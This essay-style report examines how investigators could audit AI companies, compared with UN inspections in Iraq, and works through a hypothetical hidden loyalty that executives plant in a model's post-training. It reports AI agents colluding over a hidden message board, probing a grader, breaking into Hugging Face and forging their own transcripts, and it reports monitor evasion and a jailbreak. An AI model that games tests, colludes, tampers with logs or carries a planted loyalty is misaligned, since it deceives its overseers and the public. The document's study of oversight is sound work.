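Some people destroy evidence even after being told to preserve it. One KPMG partner deleted text messages containing exam answers after the firm had ordered staff to keep such messages, and urged a colleague to do the same and call it an accident. An American military contractor deleted texts about rigged bids after a litigation hold and pleaded guilty in April 2025, according to JD Supra's *Spotlight On Procedural Compliance*. Both deletions were discovered, but there is no way to count those that were not.

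A preservation duty also usually begins only when an investigation is announced or the company can see one coming. A company that routinely deletes its training logs after 90 days does not breach this duty if nobody suspects it during those 90 days, unless another rule requires it to keep them.

When a party has destroyed records, a court can sometimes draw an adverse inference, presuming that the records would have hurt that party. In American federal civil cases, a judge may instruct the jury to presume this if the judge finds that a party deliberately deprived its opponent of electronic records. EU law on foreign subsidies has a milder version. If a company does not supply the necessary information, the Commission may decide on the "facts available", and according to Houthoff's *New step in FSR enforcement* (2026), the result may be less favourable than if the company had cooperated.

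An adverse inference removes much of the benefit of destroying evidence by putting the risk of error on the party that destroyed it, but it doesn't recover the lost facts. A court could rule against an AI company that wiped its logs and still not know whether the model has a hidden loyalty, or to whom. Judges therefore tend to look for intent before presuming the worst. If the Security Council had drawn a full adverse inference from Iraq's unilateral destruction, it would have wrongly concluded that Iraq still had weapons, as several governments did.

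### When paying the fine is worth it

EU law caps fines for obstruction at 1% of a company's turnover, and the Commission has stayed far below the cap. These are the cases it listed when it fined IFF:

| Company | What it did | Fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON, 2008 | Broke a seal | €38 million | 0.14% |
| Suez Environnement and Lyonnaise des Eaux, 2011 | Broke a seal | €8 million | 0.065% |
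| Energetický a průmyslový holding and EP Investment Advisors | Used a blocked email account and diverted incoming mail | €2.5 million | 0.25% |
| IFF, 2024 | Deleted messages | €15.9 million | 0.15% |

The Commission says a fine should ensure that obstruction does "not pay off". Whether it does depends on what the evidence would have proved. For a guilty company that counts only money, destroying evidence pays when

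*fall in the chance of the main fine × main fine > chance of detection × obstruction fine*

The fine for taking part in a cartel can reach 10% of turnover. A guilty company with a turnover of €10 billion that expected the maximum fines would lose €1 billion for the cartel and €100 million for the obstruction. Even if the Commission were certain to notice the destruction, destroying evidence would reduce the company's expected fines if it lowered the chance of the cartel fine by more than ten percentage points. If the obstruction fine were 0.15% of turnover, as IFF's was, a reduction of just over 1.5 points would be enough.

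Forensic recovery can reduce the incentive to destroy evidence more than a larger fine for obstruction would. If specialists restore the deleted messages, as they did at IFF, the chance of the main fine does not fall, and the company pays both fines. The Commission has also increased the main fine because of obstruction in several cartel cases. Criminal penalties probably deter the employee who would delete the messages better than a fine borne by shareholders, because a company cannot serve a prison sentence for its managers. Even so, the Samsung sentences were short, one of them suspended, and the KPMG convictions did not stand.

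The arithmetic also applies only if the company wants money. Leaders who had secretly trained a model to serve them would want influence, whose value a fine based on turnover could not reflect, and they might lose the company and go to prison if the records came out. They would have reason to accept almost any fine that left them in charge.

Penalties that continue until a company complies are closer to the oil embargo on Iraq than a single fine is. Under the foreign-subsidy rules, the Commission can impose periodic penalties of 5% of a company's average daily turnover. Over a year that would come to 5% of annual turnover, five times the cap on a single fine. The growing total gives a company more and more reason to hand over records it is withholding. But a company that has already destroyed the records cannot end the penalties by handing them over.

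## What outside investigators of AI companies have been allowed to see

KPMG, E.ON and Temu faced inspectors with legal authority. Outsiders who investigate AI companies have mostly come by invitation, on terms the company helped to write. The most detailed public account of such a visit concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

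### Three people, six days and seven questions

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use an inquiry at OpenAI to show that nobody has settled how much authority an outside auditor should have. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact anything that was not public. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) confirms all of these limits, but its details make some look milder and others more serious.

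OpenAI first offered the team two days of access at the end of July. It invited them back for two days on 5 August, after they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and for two more on 15 August, after they reported that the data were incomplete.

Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, and how the behaviour had arisen in training, which is where an inquiry into a hidden loyalty would need to start.

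OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

The investigators could not query the main model, an experimental one that OpenAI called its "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack and its own researchers could not use it either.

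OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except the scope and general terms of the investigators' work. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They kept the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they said it had not, except where noted in the text.

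### Checking data that the company had chosen

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on data that OpenAI supplied at their request. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. This method can miss agents whose involvement the company has not yet recognised. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. After removing duplicates, the team had about 1,300 transcripts in total.

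They could test how complete this set was because they also had a copy of the message board. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts had small gaps. This resembles UNSCOM's material balances, but UNSCOM got its best counts from foreign suppliers, whereas OpenAI provided both the transcripts and the copy of the board. A company trying to deceive investigators could have removed an agent from both, although it would have had to find every trace of that agent.

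On 6 July, before the investigators arrived, OpenAI replaced the software repository that the agents were using as a message board, which erased the earlier messages. This was an ordinary security measure, taken while dealing with a security problem that the agents had caused. But the investigators saw only one transcript from the days before the replacement, and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps from that period.

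### What the agents had done

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code, the "flag". Its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in the shared repository, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

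Within hours the agents worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right answer. They held back because they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to see how they got it. Dozens or hundreds of agents at a time then worked on ways to deceive this grader, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were looking mainly for information about how the grader worked, and less for answers to steal.

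The agents also tampered with the records the investigators were reading. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and the investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these were obvious small tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler forgeries, which would be hard to detect.

The three investigators could not read all the material in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. One reading agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators did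 not notice the reading agents lying, but were not confident they would have caught a lie. UN inspectors had taken a similar risk when they let Iraq copy and translate seized computer files. Anyone investigating a hidden loyalty would need to use a different company's model to read the evidence.

The investigators found a substantial amount in six days, much of it embarrassing to OpenAI. But they were investigating the agents, and OpenAI wanted to know what the agents had done. Its staff answered questions, provided more data and raised the limits on how fast the investigators could run their analysis. Leaders who were themselves under suspicion could have kept to the original two days and the first 285 transcripts without breaking the agreement.

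METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided for running its models. The investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. A UN inspector could damage his relations with Baghdad and still return the next month, because Iraq had no right to refuse him.

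### Who decides what the public reads

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to bring in embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with continuing access. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise, and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

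According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relied on unnamed people who knew of the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, because they feared that trade secrets would leak to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, as Iraq's minders had watched UN inspectors. By 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators had apparently softened. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said its practice was to redact confidential information.

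More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The companies have reason to fear giving evaluators access, since an evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could be valuable to another. But readers may need the same information to judge the risk.

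Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them and that they worked on company computers that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, though they had kept the right to do so in METR's Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

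METR's other project was at Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data, from August to October, and interviewed staff. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the work. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could explain this estimate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

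Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster and add to the danger. That reason is serious and may be the true one, but a reader can't tell it from a wish to avoid embarrassment, because the published report would look the same either way. In Iraq, the Security Council saw the inspectors' reports, even when UNSCOM kept some of its evidence confidential. An evaluator could similarly give a full copy to a regulator and publish a redacted one.

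### Evaluators inside the companies

In November 2026 OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors. They are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI systems, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the formal terms. Each group has a set task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model based on how the model's attempts score, and can set its own priorities within that run.

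The assessors have far more access than outsiders had a year earlier, and can see unreleased models, training data and source code where their task calls for it. But Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four groups could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees.

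The rules on interviews are the closest modern equivalent of Iraq's minders. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's own statement of the terms, under which Apollo cannot publish anything it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee could therefore tell Apollo that a senior manager had altered the training data, and if Apollo could not verify this itself, OpenAI could keep the allegation out of print by declining to confirm it.

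Apollo did win one useful protection, the right to report when OpenAI declines to confirm something and to explain how that limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Employees also have to believe that talking is safe. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones. The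 public evidence does not show why OpenAI dismissed them, but staff who believe Balesni will be careful around the assessors.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, thinks Goodfire's role closely resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm. He welcomes the programme but considers Altman's promise unmet. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic was still settling what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such schemes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave little weight to their findings.

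### What the law can compel

The strongest inspection law for AI models is the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage limit is three times the one for obstructing a cartel inspection.

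The Commission exercises these powers over models by request, however. It has to state its reasons and set a period for access, and the company assembles the material. The Act gives officials no right to enter the laboratory to check a model's training. They have wider powers, which can include unannounced visits, over products that a company builds on its own model, but only to check that those products comply with the rules on products.

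California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. It also protects some safety staff who report serious dangers, but it does not require an outside audit. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers while taking a test. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the law did not require a report of the attack, because it defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from models outside an evaluation.

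Two other California bills, as introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors register with the state (AB 1405) and let the state recognise private bodies to certify AI models (SB 813). Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A company that knows when its audit will happen can tidy its files beforehand, as KPMG did. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress.

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but Reuters notes that the accord does not specify how to carry out the reviews. Trump calls it "morally binding", though it has no legal force. OpenAI presented its November programme as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

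Government testers also depend on the companies. Before OpenAI released its model GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's refusals, in six hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, but that the institute could not verify the final version.

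An ordinary lawsuit may give outsiders more access than any of these. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In an American civil case each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. The process is slow, company lawyers sit in on the questioning, and judges can keep trade secrets sealed. A lawsuit also needs a legal claim, and a suspicion of hidden loyalty might not be enough for one.

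### Inspectors who stay, and alarms that need no accuser

Two proposals of 2026 would go further than any existing law. Both come from people thinking about treaties between states.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes "whole-lab inspection" to police an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Inspectors from each country would work inside the other's leading AI companies. They could enter laboratories and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already record much of this for their own purposes, so the inspectors would need only permission to read it. They could use AI agents to search the logs and investigate whatever looked wrong.

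To find secret sites, officials would subtract the chips at declared projects from the totals in chip makers' production and sales records, then check satellite images and electricity use. This is another material balance, and it suits the chip industry because very few firms can make the most advanced chips.

The commentary's confidence that inspectors could spot unapproved training rests on the companies' own monitoring. If the leaders were the suspects, they would control what the systems recorded, at least until the inspectors moved in. Inspectors who stay for months make concealment harder, because they get to know the staff and notice when a log does not fit what they have seen. But they would also work for a rival power and could steal secrets. The commentary replies that AI secrets are already easy to steal, which is unlikely to reassure companies that worry about admitting even three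 visitors from a nonprofit. UNSCOM's history with the CIA suggests that a government with inspectors in place will be tempted to use them for other purposes.

The other proposal, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, comes from Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, arms-control researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden. They studied 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties nearly always inspected each other. Treaties with many members were about ten times as likely to use inspectors from a standing institution, and such inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often.

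The researchers therefore propose a new inspectorate with three layers:

- a monitoring network that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports, traffic to cloud services and whatever companies volunteered;
- on-site inspections, either as routine visits to the largest facilities or after an anomaly or a government's request;
- a challenge inspection that would start automatically when computer use looked abnormal.

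With an automatic trigger, an inspection doesn't depend on someone being willing to make an accusation. Under existing treaties a government usually has to accuse another before a challenge inspection can begin, and the researchers observe that nobody does so when the suspect has a powerful ally. The IAEA has rarely used its right to special inspections, which fits this pattern, and UNSCOM lost much of its force once the Security Council was divided. A company would also find it harder to call an automatic alarm a political attack.

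It can respond only to what the network measures, though. Abnormal power use might reveal a large secret training run, but a small change in post-training would look like routine work. The researchers also expect recruitment to be difficult, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

### The powers side by side

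The columns below follow the powers that mattered most in Iraq.

| Arrangement | Choose any site | Arrive without notice | Copy records | Question staff alone | Publish freely | Punish refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN inspectors in Iraq, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No guarantee; minders sat in | Reported to the Security Council | The Council could, by embargo or force |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | No | No | Only data OpenAI supplied | Nine researchers answered questions | OpenAI could redact non-public information | No |
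| METR at Anthropic | No | No | Only data Anthropic supplied | Interviewed staff | Heavy redactions | No |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | No | No | Agreed material only | Pre-approved staff | Confidential material excepted; can report refusals | No |
| White House accord | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| California SB 53 | No | No | Company sends reports | No | Companies publish their own policies | Civil penalties |
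| EU AI Act, for models | No | No | Can demand documents and source code | No stated right | Must protect trade secrets | Fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| US civil lawsuit | Through the court | No | Yes, if relevant | Under oath, with lawyers present | Judge can seal evidence | Judge can impose sanctions |
| Whole-lab inspection (proposed) | Yes | Inspectors already inside | Yes, by reading all logs | Yes, though not expressly alone | Not stated | Export controls or sabotage |
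| Uppsala design (proposed) | After an alarm or request, or as routine | Not stated | Monitoring data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

No arrangement now operating would let an investigator inspect a part of an AI company where the company didn't expect them, as UN teams did at sites such as Abu Ghraib. Conditions for interviews in Iraq were little better than they are at AI companies today, and for much the same reason, since the inspected party insisted on knowing what its people said. An embedded assessor does have one advantage that UN teams usually lacked, which is being in the building for weeks and able to come back the next morning with another question.

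### How much assurance an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for judging such arrangements. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its training processes, use of computing power, records of decisions and staff. At the highest level, AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

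"Frontier AI Auditing", a January 2026 paper, placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. It recommended AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies and judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A hidden loyalty arranged by a company's leaders would be a significant deception by the company, so on this scale only an AAL-4 audit could rule it out. METR's access has grown since January, but its investigators have mostly depended on the companies for their data. Some of the people who drew up the scale work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from demand for deeper audits, but they had little to gain from admitting that nobody can yet perform the deepest ones.

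Goyal and colleagues used a small simulation to test how much extra access helps an auditor. They trained 1,500 simple classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and imagined a developer who sometimes reports the response to one input as the response to another. A detection program that saw only the reported answers did much worse than one that could also see the classifier's internal calculations. In a separate experiment on catching lies by four large language models, a little internal access helped a great deal, but further access added little. Both experiments used genuine internal data. A company that falsified its answers might also falsify its internal data, unless the auditor ran the model on a machine that the company did not control.

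Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings expire when the facts behind them change, since a company can retrain a model within days of a clean report. They want an official body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise the auditors. That body would have to keep its inspection plans secret, which the PCAOB failed to do in the KPMG case.

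## Testing each inspection method on an AI company with a hidden loyalty in its model

The audits that AI companies now accept were not designed for cases in which the company's leaders are the suspects. This section tries the UN inspectors' methods one at a time on an invented case of this kind.

Suppose an AI company sells a large language model to newspapers, banks and ministries. In March its chief executive, its head of research and three engineers alter the model's post-training so that it favours the chief executive when users ask about his businesses or his critics, and behaves normally on other subjects. The company releases the model in June. In December an engineer who has left the company tells a regulator that she saw odd examples in the training data that spring. She is right, but the regulator can't know that yet and has to investigate in a way that would also be fair to the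 chief executive if he were innocent.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, explain why post-training is a weak point. Outsiders can tamper with pre-training by planting text on the public internet, but most post-training data are private, so tampering with them usually takes inside access. Companies probably also check post-training data less carefully. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that current models could scheme for someone in every situation without a cue, so the invented loyalty is simple and appears only on certain subjects.

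### The traces and who holds them

The alteration would leave traces in several places:

| Trace | What an investigator could learn | Holder inside the company | Possible holder outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples and scoring instructions | What staff taught the model to do | Data team | Contractors who wrote or rated examples |
| Job logs | Who started which run, when, and on what data | Infrastructure team | Cloud provider, for machines and hours only |
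| Saved versions of the model | When the behaviour appeared | Research team | Usually nobody |
| History of code and data changes | Who made a change and who approved it | Engineering | A code-hosting service, if the company uses one |
| Messages | Who asked for the change, and why | Company chat, personal phones | The messaging provider, the other person in the conversation |
| Bills | How much computing and labour the company bought | Finance | Cloud provider and contractors |
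| The model's answers | How it treats the chief executive | Usage logs | Customers who kept them |

The executives could order the deletion of everything in the third column. The outside copies would survive, but most of them record quantities and dates and contain little evidence of what the model learned. The main exceptions are the contractors' copies of training examples and the customers' archives of the model's answers. A newspaper that has kept six months of the model's summaries, for example, has evidence that the company cannot alter, and could hand it over the same day if its confidentiality obligations allowed.

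### Arriving without notice

A surprise visit works only if the evidence takes longer to remove than the inspectors take to get in. The calutron magnets took days to move, but the executives' engineers could delete job logs and training examples with a few commands, perhaps from home, before the police got past reception. A warrant would get investigators into the building on the first day, but it would not stop anyone from deleting the records.

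Treaties with short notice periods would do no better. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes the challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which can begin within 12 hours of notification and which the suspected state cannot refuse. That leaves little time to hide evidence at a chemical plant, but it is ample time to alter a log file. The START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union suggests a better model. Each side could keep inspectors permanently at certain of the other's sites, so they did not need surprise. They checked every departing vehicle and container big enough to hold a banned missile.

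The equivalent at an AI company is to copy records as staff create them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, copies in different places, and regular checks that the copies still match. Their advice is for a company protecting itself. When the leaders are the suspects, an outside custodian whom they can neither instruct nor dismiss has to hold at least one copy.

The storage needed depends on what the custodian keeps. Two million training conversations of about 10 kilobytes each take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Saving one version a day over two months of post-training would take 120 terabytes, or a handful of large hard drives. Saving a version after each of 10,000 training steps would take 20,000 terabytes, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that such complete records would probably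 create a serious storage problem. Daily versions are a reasonable compromise.

For material that the company considers too secret to hand over, the custodian could keep only a digital fingerprint, a technique the IAEA used when it copied Iraqi hard drives in 2003. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes the same technique for weapons software, so that inspectors can check later that nobody has changed what they approved. A fingerprint does not reveal a file's contents. If the executives later altered the file, the mismatch would reveal the change, but if they deleted it, the regulator could prove that it had existed but could not read it.

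The custodian must also have been in place by March. A custodian appointed in December would receive whatever the executives had left. If the regulator could make a cloud provider freeze the company's stored data before the company heard of the inquiry, the freeze would save what still existed then.

Surprise would still be useful for questioning people. Investigators who interviewed the post-training staff separately on the same morning, and took their phones under warrant, could hear each person's account before the staff had agreed on a common one.

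### Reading the training data

If a copy of the post-training data survives, the regulator would have to search two million conversations for signs of the loyalty, much as the searchers in Baghdad had to recognise a progress report among payrolls. One person reading a conversation a minute, eight hours each working day, would need more than sixteen years.

An AI system can do the first reading. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this on data they had used to give small language models a hidden loyalty to one politician. They mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random from each mixture, and had another model rate from one to five how worrying each was.

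| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated five | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a sample of 100, but harder to apply at full scale. In each sample the rating model gave its top score to two harmless conversations, or about 2% of them. At that rate it would raise about 40,000 false alarms in two million conversations. If the engineers had planted 2,000 examples, the samples suggest that the rating model would miss about half, and the investigators would have to find the rest among those false alarms. Reading 100 random conversations would rarely help either, because about nine times in ten they would include none of the 2,000.

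Because of the former engineer's tip, the regulator knows whom the loyalty is supposed to benefit, so it can pull out every conversation that touches on the chief executive, his companies or his critics. If there were 5,000 such conversations, ten people could read them all in a little over a day.

If inspectors read the training data and found nothing suspicious, that would not clear the company. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which an AI reader failed to pick out planted examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the planting worked. The two also know of no method that detects some newer kinds of planting.

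Training examples are also weaker evidence of intent than the papers from the car park, because an example that praises the chief executive might come from an admirer or a careless contractor. The scoring instructions are closer to a progress report, because someone wrote them to tell other people, or another model, which answers to reward. A record of what staff added after the usual checks would be nearly as useful.

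The regulator needs the right to copy the whole post-training dataset, along with its scoring instructions and change history, under a warrant broad enough that a court will later admit the evidence. If the regulator has that right and a copy of the data survives, seizure could be more productive than it was in Iraq, because a computer can sort the pages and inspectors don't have to choose among them overnight.

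### Computing bills and other outside records

UNSCOM caught Iraq with a material balance, and an investigator can draw up the same kind of account for computing. Chips running in a data centre supply a number of chip-hours. The company's job logs should explain where those hours went. Here is a year's balance with invented figures:

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Supply, from cloud bills and the company's own machines | 100 million |
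| Use that the job logs explain | 96 million |
| Idle time, repairs and crashed jobs (estimate) | 3 million, give or take 2 million |
| Remainder to explain | 1 million, give or take 2 million |
| The altered post-training run | 50,000 |

The run the regulator is looking for is one fortieth the size of the uncertainty in the estimate, so the balance would look the same with or without it. In Iraq, the amount of growth medium missing was far larger than any error in the hospitals' figures. A secret project that used 10 million chip-hours to train a whole new model would also stand out, so the method is worth using to look for projects of that size.

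The balance fails here for a second reason, which is that the conspirators altered a run the company was going to carry out anyway, so every hour of computing has an honest entry in the log. Iraq had no plausible civilian use for 39 tons of medium, but every AI company has a legitimate use for post-training. A company that owns its data centres also has no cloud bill, so the regulator would have to estimate its supply of computing from chip purchases and electricity use.

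Individual records can be more revealing than totals. If the cloud provider lists a job that is missing from the company's own log, the company has to explain why, much as Iraq had to explain orders that it had denied but a supplier had confirmed. The instructions that a contractor received for rating answers may reveal even more, since they have to be plain enough for strangers to follow. If the executives used their own engineers instead of a contractor, no such instructions would exist.

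Customers' archives would show whether the model's answers about the chief executive changed after June. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. A ministry that did so might notice that one model was unusually favorable to the chief executive, though it could not tell from the answers whether anyone had intended this.

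UNSCOM waited months or years for foreign governments to obtain sales figures, but a regulator can serve a legal order directly on a domestic supplier. The order should forbid the supplier from warning its customer, because some cloud providers own shares in the AI companies they serve. The law would also have to make providers keep job records for a year or two. Otherwise, a provider might have routinely deleted its March records by December.

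### Former staff, and a team that keeps shrinking

Insiders have exposed programmes that went undetected under treaties. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union developed biological weapons in breach of a convention that had no inspections, and that defectors revealed the programme. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicised Iran's secret nuclear work, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed violations.

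The engineer in this case is safer than Hussein Kamel was, but her contract may forbid her to discuss confidential work, and she may own shares that would lose their value if the company collapsed. She also saw only some examples, so she can't say who ordered them. The regulator should check her account as inspectors could check Kamel's, starting with whether her job gave her access to that data in the spring.

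The chance that anyone talks depends heavily on how many people know. If each of *n* people would report the scheme with probability *p*, and each decides independently, the chance of at least one report is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each person independently had a 5% chance of reporting, a group of fifty would produce at least one report 92% of the time, a group of five 23% and a group of two 10%. The real figures for small groups are probably lower, because a chief executive would choose people he trusted.

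AI is reducing the number of engineers an executive would need to alter a model's post-training. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. Many AI companies also aim to automate research. An executive who once needed several engineers might eventually need only one, or none.

An executive who used AI agents to plant the loyalty would have fewer human witnesses but would leave more written evidence. AI agents get their instructions in text, and companies commonly log what the agents do. An investigator who obtained the log of the agent that prepared the training examples might read the order word for word, which UNSCOM rarely could. The executives control those logs too, so an outside custodian should receive them along with the training data.

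The law would have to release human witnesses from any promise of silence when they talk to the regulator, and compensate them for the pay and shares they lose by speaking. Interviews should take place without the company's lawyers. Someone also has to be responsible for the witness until the case ends, which nobody was for Kamel. Even then, an insider's account is mainly useful for finding records, and nobody should be convicted on one former employee's word.

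### Finding out who gave the order

The regulator would also have to look for the people responsible, as UNSCOM did when it investigated Iraq's concealment mechanism, because the model's behaviour would show only whom it favours. A loyalty to the chief executive could be the work of an admiring engineer acting alone, or of an enemy trying to disgrace the chief executive.

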